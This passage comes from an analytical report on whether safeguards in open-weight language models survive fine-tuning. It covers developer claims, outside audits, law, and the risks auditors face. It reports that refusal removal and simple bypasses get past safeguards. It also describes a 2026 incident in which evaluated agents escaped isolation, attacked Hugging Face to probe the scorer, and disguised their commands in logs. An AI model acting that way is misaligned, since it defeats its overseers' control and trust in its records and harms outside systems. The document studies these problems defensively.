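The inventors handled this well in most respects. They confirmed a critic's finding with their own experiment, published the result and narrowed the claim to fit. But someone who reads only the abstract would still overestimate the safeguards. The inventors write in the revised abstract that attackers "cannot" remove them, but report in the appendix that a safeguard held for 500 steps against "nearly all" attackers. "Nearly all" is accurate, because one of the inventors' own biosecurity attacks almost completely undid the safeguard, so even the revised abstract is false if taken literally.

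The episode also shows why a durability claim needs a version number. For almost ten weeks the only public biosecurity model was the faulty one, and people who downloaded it may still have it. A successful attack on that model doesn't refute a claim about its replacement, and the old copies are no safer if the replacement tests well. If a paper reports testing "TAR" without naming the release, readers can't tell which claim the result bears on.

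### What developers report

TAR's claim appeared in a research paper, but Casper and colleagues found hardly any durability claims to test in the documentation that developers publish with their models. They picked the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025, based on October 2025 figures from the hosting site Hugging Face, and took each one's most downloaded model. They then searched the models' technical reports and model cards for safety measures that matter particularly for open weights.

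| Measure | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on training data. The documentation for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 had a paragraph, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section. Some of these passages are about the data for later safety fine-tuning rather than the pretraining data, although there is better evidence of durability for filtering pretraining data. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 had nothing on any of the five measures.

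Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. They offer three possible explanations: developers aren't using these methods, they use them without writing about it, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The survey also recorded only whether a topic came up, not the quality of the work. It left out separate filter programs, which several of these companies publish.

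A developer that publishes a precise durability claim risks embarrassment if outsiders refute it, and can avoid that risk by publishing nothing. Casper and colleagues think private developers currently have limited incentives to build strong safeguards for open models. Developers' incentives to make claims about those safeguards are probably limited too.

Some releases in 2026 came with more detail. Thinking Machines reported testing versions of Inkling that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, but it did not report scores for dangerous capability. Moonshot, a Chinese company, went further in one respect by publishing a figure for what its safeguard had achieved.

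### Moonshot's hacking figures

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

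| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, Maier (2026) calls this a rare with-and-without comparison. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming.

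Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive abilities. The reduction is relative to a model that Moonshot never released. K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of the tasks as K3, although a reader could easily take the report to mean that it is worse at hacking. Its score rose by 47.7 points over K3's and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase.

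The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. Maier reports that each model had three attempts at a task. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, six attempts would raise the success rates of the two versions of K3.1 Pro to 96.4% and 99.1%, shrinking the gap from 9.5 percentage points to 2.7. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would probably shrink more slowly, but an attacker who kept trying would still lose less from the removal than the 9.5-point gap implies.

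Moonshot's claim that it removed certain data is hard to prove wrong because it describes a process, and outsiders can't see the training data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could one day let a developer prove it had left out a particular kind of material without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof currently takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data. The scores measure an outcome, which is easier to check in principle, but the test is Moonshot's own and outsiders don't have the unreleased version for comparison.

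Moonshot's stated aim is also hard to pin down. Constantin describes it as not pushing the limits of what *freely available* models can do. Maier describes it as not extending the *absolute* frontier, and adds that Moonshot places the model behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the released model could break into simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three of them it did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. This result counts against Moonshot if the aim was to stay within the limits of open models, but not if it was to stay behind the best closed models, because Anthropic has stronger closed models than the one it matched.

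None of this shows whether the effect of the removal would last. According to Constantin and Maier, Moonshot claimed only that the score was lower at release, not that it would stay low after further training. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether it would. Durability matters here because the released model scored only 4.7 points below DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test, and the untrimmed version would have scored above it. An attacker who recovered half of what the removal took away would bring K3.1 Pro about level with DeepSeek's model, so even Moonshot's own figures leave little margin for its claim that it did not raise the limit for open models.

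Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals seem unlikely to make up the difference. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under a simple bypass that left the weights unchanged. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that safeguards did not stop the earlier Kimi K3 from attempting to develop exploits in British and American government tests. These tests measure refusal, so they neither support nor refute a claim that the model lacks certain knowledge.

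A testable version of Moonshot's claim would name the released file, specify a test that outsiders can run, and state how much further training the model could undergo and still score below, say, 85% on that test. Outsiders could then try to prove the claim wrong without seeing the training data or the untrimmed model.

### Whether precise claims help attackers

One objection to precise claims is that they give attackers a target. If a developer announces that a safeguard withstands 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, an attacker knows to prepare more. Without that figure, an attacker who has failed at 5 million tokens may give up because they don't know whether success is near.

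This deterrent is weak for most current safeguards. The attacker already has the weights and can look for the limit privately, so the claim would save them only a few cheap experiments. But a business choosing a model, or an official deciding whether a release is acceptable, has no comparable way to find out how durable the safeguard is.

The objection is stronger when each attempt is expensive. If good training data on a dangerous subject costs as much as O'Brien and colleagues think, it would really help attackers to know in advance how much they need.

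Even then, the developer can state the terms of a claim without publishing a method. "The safeguard held in every run up to 10 million tokens" doesn't reveal where it eventually fails, which data work best or which settings to use. The developer could share those details only with vetted testers, but everyone else would then have to trust those testers or find a successful attack independently. TAR's inventors were much more open. They published their code and the result of each attack, including those that worked, and this allowed critics to find the faults in the tests.

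### Legal consequences

A false durability claim could have legal consequences. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and that a company could become liable if criminals can easily adapt its model to cause serious damage. A developer that relied on a safeguard it knew to be weak would presumably be in a worse legal position than one that had tested its safeguard properly.

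California has a more specific rule. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, bars developers of the most compute-intensive models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

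This rule could cover a claim that a very large model's biological-weapons safeguard survives fine-tuning. It would not cover a claim about abusive language or a university group's claim about a defence for a small model. The good-faith exemption would also protect a company that made an honest mistake like the one with TAR's random seeds, at least until the company learned of the mistake and kept repeating the claim.

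The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and has no fines of its own. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it. This provision doesn't directly cover a misleading claim in a public model card, although the Commission could ask the developer for the evidence behind the claim.

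Both sets of rules work better against precise claims than vague ones. A prosecutor could compare "withstands 10 million tokens" with a company's internal test results, but would struggle to prove that "robust" was false. Punishing false statements without requiring precise ones might therefore encourage developers to write less or to be vaguer. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to state how much tampering a safeguard is supposed to survive.

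## Who should test, when, and with what access

Developers rarely state how much tampering their safeguards should survive, so outside testers mostly have to choose their own tests. Once the weights are public, they can run those tests without permission and publish whatever they find. Testing before release can still change the decision to release, but it requires the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions, including limits on publication. Much of the argument about who should test comes from the difficulty of giving testers both influence over the release and freedom to publish.

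### What the weights give a tester

A tester with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models also need access to the weights and internal activity, citing *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others. This matters for durability because prompts show only how the model behaves with its current weights, and an attacker can change those.

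*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows that researchers' access to a model strongly affects what they do with it. Most of the studies it covers that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights, and CSET considers the fine-tuning APIs for closed models generally less useful for such work. Researchers who used closed models did little besides prompt them.

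Once developers publish a model's weights, they also can't control who tests it. The critics of RepNoise and TAR started from files that anyone could download. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published a pilot test of terrorist misuse that included open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed, and reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on them. No developer had to approve removing the refusals or running the test.

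### What outsiders still lack

To find out how much a safeguard contributes, a tester needs the same model without it. This was easy with TAR, which was applied to a public Llama model. When a company builds a safeguard into its own release, that company may be the only one with the unprotected version, as Moonshot is with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some developers publish the pretrained model alongside the finished one, which lets outsiders measure what refusal training added. They still can't measure the effect of filtering the pretraining data, because the pretrained model was already trained on the filtered data.

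Outsiders usually can't see the training data. They can find that a model does badly on biology questions, but they can't tell whether the developer filtered out biology text or simply had little of it. They also can't rule out that the test questions were in the training data.

Computing resources are a problem mainly with the largest models. Storing a model at ordinary precision takes two bytes of memory per weight, but fine-tuning all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the training program keeps several other numbers for each one.

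| Model | Parameters | Memory to hold the weights | Memory to fine-tune all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1.5 terabytes | 12 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 45 terabytes |

Compression and low-rank adapters reduce these figures a good deal. Forkast, a news site, reports that the Kimi K3 download is about 1.56 terabytes. Even so, a university group that can attack Llama-3-8B on one or two processors would need a sizeable cluster for the other two. This is probably one reason most independent tests have used small models.

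What outsiders lack most is time before release, which only the developer can give them.

### The outside review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had outsiders review its malicious fine-tuning tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this kind of methodology review, in which outsiders comment on the company's tests, from independent evaluation, in which they test a model with their own methods. OpenAI said it chose a review because the work needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have.

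The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR, the reviewers received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The results and transcripts came from o4-mini, the closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the attack. The reviewers then met the researchers for a question session, which lasted one hour according to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card. OpenAI took their advice into account when it later attacked gpt-oss itself.

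OpenAI limited the advice it would consider. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either the extraction of dangerous capabilities or further tests. It also had to be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. It made 17 recommendations:

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented, by METR's count |
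|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The review did improve the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, a biology test that asks the model to find errors in published laboratory procedures, had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training data closer to that test, wrote a new test from unpublished procedures, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of skill. This separation matters for any test of a model whose safety training has been removed, because an attack that leaves some refusals in place makes the model look less capable than it is.

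OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. METR marked only six of its own recommendations as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones from the other reviewers. But if METR made 17 of the 22, the others made only five in total. Someone presumably split or merged a few items, so the adoption rates are only approximate.

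OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to use stronger software around the model in every test, letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this and expected little further gain. Another was to compare gpt-oss with closed models while scoring each refusal as zero. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little.

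The remaining recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" capability, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it considered it a unique signal. METR explains that this choice mattered because o3, the closed model OpenAI used as a yardstick, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why o3 was below High. OpenAI had a fair technical reason to keep it, and the new test gave similar results, but outsiders can't tell how much either counted because OpenAI keeps its thresholds private. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them.

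OpenAI's argument for a review instead of a test is only partly convincing. SecureBio ran its own tests on the attacked version of gpt-oss, so outsiders could examine the result even if they couldn't do the training themselves. A company could also lend its machines and have its engineers run an attack that outsiders design. That would independently test whether a different team would have elicited more capability from the model, which a review can't settle.

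### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai used a different arrangement for GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 14 August 2026, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it would test and strengthen its controls and give access only to selected security partners.

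*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view because it sells closed models, but the warning could still be right.

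Two weeks is enough to find and report some serious flaws, which benefits the partners and their customers, but it is short for a durability audit. *TamperBench* ran 320 fine-tuning attacks on each model. Running that many one after another in 14 days would leave about an hour for each, including scoring, on a model almost a hundred times larger than the biggest in its main experiment. More machines would help, but wider research into how people might misuse a model takes longer still. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, quotes an estimate of weeks, months or sometimes years for substantial research of this kind.

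The bigger weakness is that the public can't see what the two weeks produced. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains a long table of capability scores and no safety results. It doesn't name the partners, report what they found, or say whether anyone tried fine-tuning the model for harm. It describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both can be true if the company expected a smaller improvement, but an auditor would want to know whether it did.

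The model's page had recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and already listed 37 compressed versions. If someone now discovers that compression weakens the model's refusals, it will be too late for many of the people who downloaded it.

### Z.ai and the rules for its own field

Three months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release and rely on Z.ai's social media statement for their account of what happened. Z.ai is therefore helping to set the standard for open-weight releases while citing its own release as a good example.

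The framework isn't merely self-serving, though. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate tampering before release, including pruning, merging and distillation as well as fine-tuning, and to give auditors full access. They also call for new tests whenever a developer materially changes its training methods, even if the base model stays the same. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, so the older model's safety tests would not be enough. Outside experts commented on the framework, including Stephen Casper, who has criticised developers' reporting. The model card for GLM-5.3 would have fallen well short of the framework's demands, and anyone can now compare Z.ai's next card with them.

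The framework still leaves room for a developer to choose a lighter audit, because it sets the amount of testing by how a model compares with the closed frontier. GLM-5.3's position depends on which hacking test one consults:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in Z.ai's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

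On CyberGym, the model is level with or slightly ahead of the best closed model, as the 0.7-point difference is within sampling error for 1,507 tasks. On ExploitBench, it is far behind. A developer that picks the test therefore also picks how much outside scrutiny the model gets. A sensible rule would base scrutiny on whichever dangerous ability is nearest the frontier, and let someone other than the developer make that judgment.

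### What governments have tested

Government institutes can avoid some of these conflicts because taxpayers fund them and they don't sell models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken the clearest public position, writing in August 2025 that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and cheaply. AISI has also helped build a safeguard based on data filtering. The University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, *Deep Ignorance*, as joint work and quoted Casper, a co-author from the institute.

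That gives the UK AI Security Institute a stake in filtering, but it has since published a less favorable result. In October 2026 it assessed filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences, and found the method effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Protein and language models learn from very different data, so this doesn't overturn the language-model result, but it is a reason to test filtering separately for each.

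AISI has also tested what models can do once their refusals are gone. According to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), AISI gave 14 models long tasks that imitate the stages of a real crime. The models offered little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed ones with guardrails. These tests did not measure how much effort it takes to remove a model's refusals.

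The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The government tests of Kimi K3 that NIST reported examined the model's safeguards without tampering with them. Forkast, apparently describing the same assessment, quotes it as finding that the model helped with offensive operations "without pushback". If a model already helps with such requests, there is little point in testing how long its safeguards against them would survive fine-tuning.

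Neither institute appears to run the same attacks on every major open release and publish the results. They would be well placed to do so because they have public money and can keep some methods secret. Secrecy can be useful. For example, AISI withheld one prompt attack from most of Che and colleagues' team, so nobody could prepare a model for it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the institute's work, and a government may have its own reasons to favour a domestic developer or to value hacking skill. Academic testers who publish their methods therefore provide a useful check.

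### What the European Code asks for

The European Union comes closest to a general requirement for outside testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. The chapter binds only signatories and covers only models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, in effect the most capable ones. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody suitable.

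Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can meet part of this duty by publishing the ordinary weights, but that doesn't give evaluators any version it has made without refusals. Access to such a version would save them from having to remove the refusals themselves, and would provide the comparison that outsiders usually lack. *Beyond the Binary* adds that the Code steers developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because nobody can monitor an open model properly after release.

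Few developers seem to evaluate open-weight models in the ways their risks require. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices the team had proposed for such risks. One family met all four, and most met none. The results are consistent with the earlier survey of ten models, though Casper co-wrote both, so they aren't fully independent. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described an "adoption gap" for tampering tests and conceded that researchers still aren't sure which ones are best. A developer could reasonably cite that uncertainty for not running a particular test, but it is a poor reason to run no tests at all.

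### Payment and the right to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It argues that testing needs stable funding, and no payment depends on the result. But even if each fee is fixed in advance, a firm that earns much of its income from a few developers has a reason not to annoy them, because it wants them to hire it again.

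Control over publication is probably the more serious problem. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, assessors may use their work for non-commercial research only if OpenAI first reviews and approves it in writing. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Adan and colleagues list publishing without undue influence from the developer as a condition for independence, and a veto gives the developer a way to exert that influence.

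METR had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review for approval, and reports making one material edit. In discussing OpenAI's thresholds, it had mentioned differences between the draft and the published study, and OpenAI asked it to remove this because drafts are confidential. METR writes that the edit didn't change its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but they know that something was removed and roughly where.

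OpenAI can fairly reply that it would not show outsiders unreleased models and private training data without a confidentiality agreement, so the alternative might be no early review. Open weights also limit how long the restriction lasts, because the excerpts exempt non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available. An assessor could repeat a test on the public weights and publish the result, though not for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, which OpenAI never released.

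A better contract would let the developer remove confidential details by a deadline but not block the findings, and would let the tester say that the developer had removed something. Having a public body choose the tester and collect the fee would weaken the tie between tester and developer. The contract could also require the developer to publish dangerous-capability scores, which Thinking Machines left out for Inkling.

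### Licences and legal protection

Auditors who test downloaded weights don't risk having the developer close their accounts, but they may risk breaching the licence. NTIA notes that some licences make users accept restrictions on use and redistribution, including ethical guidelines. Read literally, a licence that forbids removing safeguards or generating harmful text also forbids a durability audit. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions.

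Developers defend use restrictions as a deterrent to abuse and as grounds for acting against it. The deterrent seems weak. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, despite an explicit ban in the licence. Criminals are even less likely to be deterred, but a university's lawyers may well be. A broad restriction could therefore discourage people who would report a weakness while hardly affecting those who would exploit it. An explicit exception for safety research would remove that problem with little downside.

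In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a wider "safe harbor", under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Signatories of the European Code make a similar promise to independent evaluators, who must in return follow rules, including ones on public safety and the disclosure of flaws. Protection can depend on a person's conduct instead of their job title, for example on whether they reported the flaw and kept the stripped model private. This responds to the usual objection that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher.

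Such promises bind only the company that makes them, so they don't protect a tester from prosecution if the model produces material that is illegal to possess. They also don't stop a developer from quietly leaving a critic out of its next round of early access, which may be a bigger threat than a lawsuit to testers who depend on that access.

### The burden on small developers

If every release needed a full outside audit, small companies and universities might stop publishing models, and researchers would lose many of the models they depend on. EU law requires regulators to keep obligations proportionate to their aims. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a three-step test for whether an evaluation justifies the burden it places on the developer in computing, staff time and delay. The first step is to determine whether the evaluation is suitable, meaning that it produces meaningful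 information. EU courts usually then ask whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and the company tests models for developers, so it has an interest in which evaluations are considered justified.

For small models, the computing is affordable. The largest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, would cost about $26 at the prices assumed earlier, so 320 attacks of that size would cost about $8,300. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search on GLM-5.3 would cost about $900,000, though the true figure would be lower for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. An academic tester probably couldn't afford that, but a company that can train such a model probably could. This is an argument for making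 the developers of the largest models pay for the computing while letting outsiders choose the attacks.

The cost of an audit includes computing, specialists for the biology tests, and people to read the answers. A small developer doesn't need all of this testing if its model is far less capable than those already available, which a cheap capability test can establish first.

The hard case is a small company that fine-tunes another developer's very capable model, because it may have few staff and still publish something dangerous. Under the European rules, as Tse and colleagues describe them, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modest fine-tuning run might remove most of the model's refusals without changing its capabilities, and the company would have to judge whether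 that significantly changes the risk. The original developer could make that judgment much easier by publishing a standard refusal test with the weights, so that anyone who fine-tunes the model can run the test before releasing their version.

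## Risks to the auditors' own tools and infrastructure

Testers take on risks when they load strangers' files onto their computers, make dangerous copies of models, sometimes give those copies tools to use, and trust other software to mark the results. Published durability audits contain little about these risks, so most of the documented cases come from related work.

### Hostile model files

A file that holds a model's weights can also hold executable code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that store only data, such as Safetensors and GGUF, from formats that store code for rebuilding the model. Pickle, which comes with Python, stores code. Malicious code hidden in a Pickle file can run on an auditor's computer as soon as the auditor loads the model.

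Qin and colleagues found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. The 929 include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Few of these files are likely to be hostile. Hugging Face's scanner had marked only 21 as unsafe, all of which Qin and colleagues count as false alarms. But hostile files do exist. *PickleBall* (2025), which describes a safer way to load Pickle files, cites a report by the security company ReversingLabs of malicious models on Hugging Face.

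One protection is a restricted loader, which follows only instructions on an approved list. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall's loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models because they needed something that wasn't on its list. A restricted loader can also have flaws. *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one in PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to train models. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a hostile file could run commands even when the user had chosen to load only the weights. Version 2.6.0 fixed this.

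Auditors can also protect themselves by scanning a file before loading it. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 hostile files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Because they built the benchmark themselves, a test on someone else's would be useful.

The rate of false alarms matters because hostile files are rare. Suppose 10 files in 10,000 are hostile and a scanner catches all of them. At PickleScan's rate, it would also flag about 2,500 safe files, and a tester who sees that many false alarms will probably start ignoring the alarms. At DITTO's rate, it would flag about 70 safe files.

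The simplest precaution is to use a data-only file whenever the developer offers one. If there is only a Pickle file, the tester can load it on an isolated machine with no internet connection, passwords or private data. Qin and colleagues used containers (isolated environments within a computer) to check PyTorch files that had no valid scan result. A checksum is no substitute for isolation, because it shows only that the tester has the same file as everyone else, and that file may be malicious.

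Durability auditors are more exposed than most users because they load many models from many sources, including copies modified by strangers. Even so, no published durability audit appears to have reported a hostile file. Hossain and colleagues describe their tests in *TamperBench* at length but don't say how they screened their downloaded models.

### Stripped models and dangerous questions

An audit that removes a model's safeguard leaves the auditor with a model that lacks it. The *TamperBench* software saves a modified copy of the model after each attack on its weights, and the main experiment involved 6,720 such attacks. Some of those copies would have been broken or barely changed, but many would have answered almost any request. Copies saved as low-rank adapters are also small files, which makes them easy to leak.

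Research teams have made different choices about what to publish:

| Team | Published | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues (OpenAI) | A general description of the attack on gpt-oss, with results | The modified weights | General details give attackers too little help to outweigh the benefits of openness |
| Dombrowski and colleagues (FAR.AI) | Their toolkit and 1,111 dangerous questions | The answers to those questions | To avoid spreading hazardous information |
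| Hossain and colleagues | Their toolkit, with attacks, defences and tests | Nothing mentioned | None |

Wallace and colleagues explain why they published the description but not why they withheld the weights. They probably did so because they had trained the model for harmful skills as well as compliance, using methods and data that few outsiders have. A copy that has only lost its refusals is less sensitive, because other people can make one themselves and often already have.

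Dombrowski and colleagues kept only the questions that an automatic filter had not rated safe. Withholding the answers removes most of the danger, but a question that names a particular method still suggests to the reader that the method might work.

There seems to be no public report of a stripped model leaking from a durability audit, but a team might not notice a leak or might not want to announce one. In a related setting, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some of the company's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, though it doesn't say whether the data was hazardous.

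Deleting a stripped model after the tests is the safest option, but then nobody can check the result by testing the same copy. An auditor can partly solve this by keeping the model's answers, which other people can grade again without the weights. Answers to the easy questions in StrongREJECT are fairly safe to store, but answers to questions about weapons need the same protection as the model.

### When the model can act

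Most durability tests only collect written answers to written questions, so the model cannot interfere with the auditors' systems. It can if testers let it run programs, as Wallace and colleagues did to measure hacking skill.

The best-documented case of interference happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation of the company's own agents. The evaluation did not test whether an open-weight model's safeguards would survive tampering.

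Each agent had to break into a piece of flawed software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared service for installing software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

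The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct codes, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents also tampered with the record of the test. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent disguised which command it was running at least once. METR saw only small-scale examples, but they show that testers can't fully trust a log that the model can influence.

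OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One team saw agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the shared service and restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again.

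OpenAI has since adopted several precautions:

- It is moving risky work to more isolated machines and has added controls to keep that work off the internet.
- It requires monitoring whenever a model of a certain capability uses tools in training or evaluation.
- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- It is training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of looking for a way around it.

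METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. Their data left out a small part of the activity. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also says that some drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

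OpenAI's precautions matter for durability audits because auditors run agents whose safeguards they have deliberately weakened. In a later test, OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. An auditor who relied on similar instructions would no longer be measuring the worst case. Auditors therefore have to use protections outside the model: isolating it, storing logs where it can't reach them, and giving a person the authority to stop the test.

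No durability audit appears to have reported a model interfering with its own test. Most of the models tested so far are probably too weak to try this. That is less true of the strongest open-weight models released in 2026, some of which are very good at hacking.

### Wrong results that look right

A fault in the grader can change the verdict on a defence without producing an error message. Hossain and colleagues scored the same malicious attacks with both versions of StrongREJECT. The rubric showed no benefit from the defence CRL, but the small trained model scored the defended model 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. A team that switched graders halfway through an audit could mistake the difference between graders for an improvement in the defence.

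The rubric version sends each answer to a company-hosted model, which creates two further problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that companies often update or withdraw such models without notice. That point concerns the models under test, but an update to a hosted grader would be just as disruptive. The paper also reports that submitting harmful requests for judgment frequently led to account suspensions. An auditor can avoid both problems by running a fixed copy of the grader locally, though a small local grader may be less accurate.

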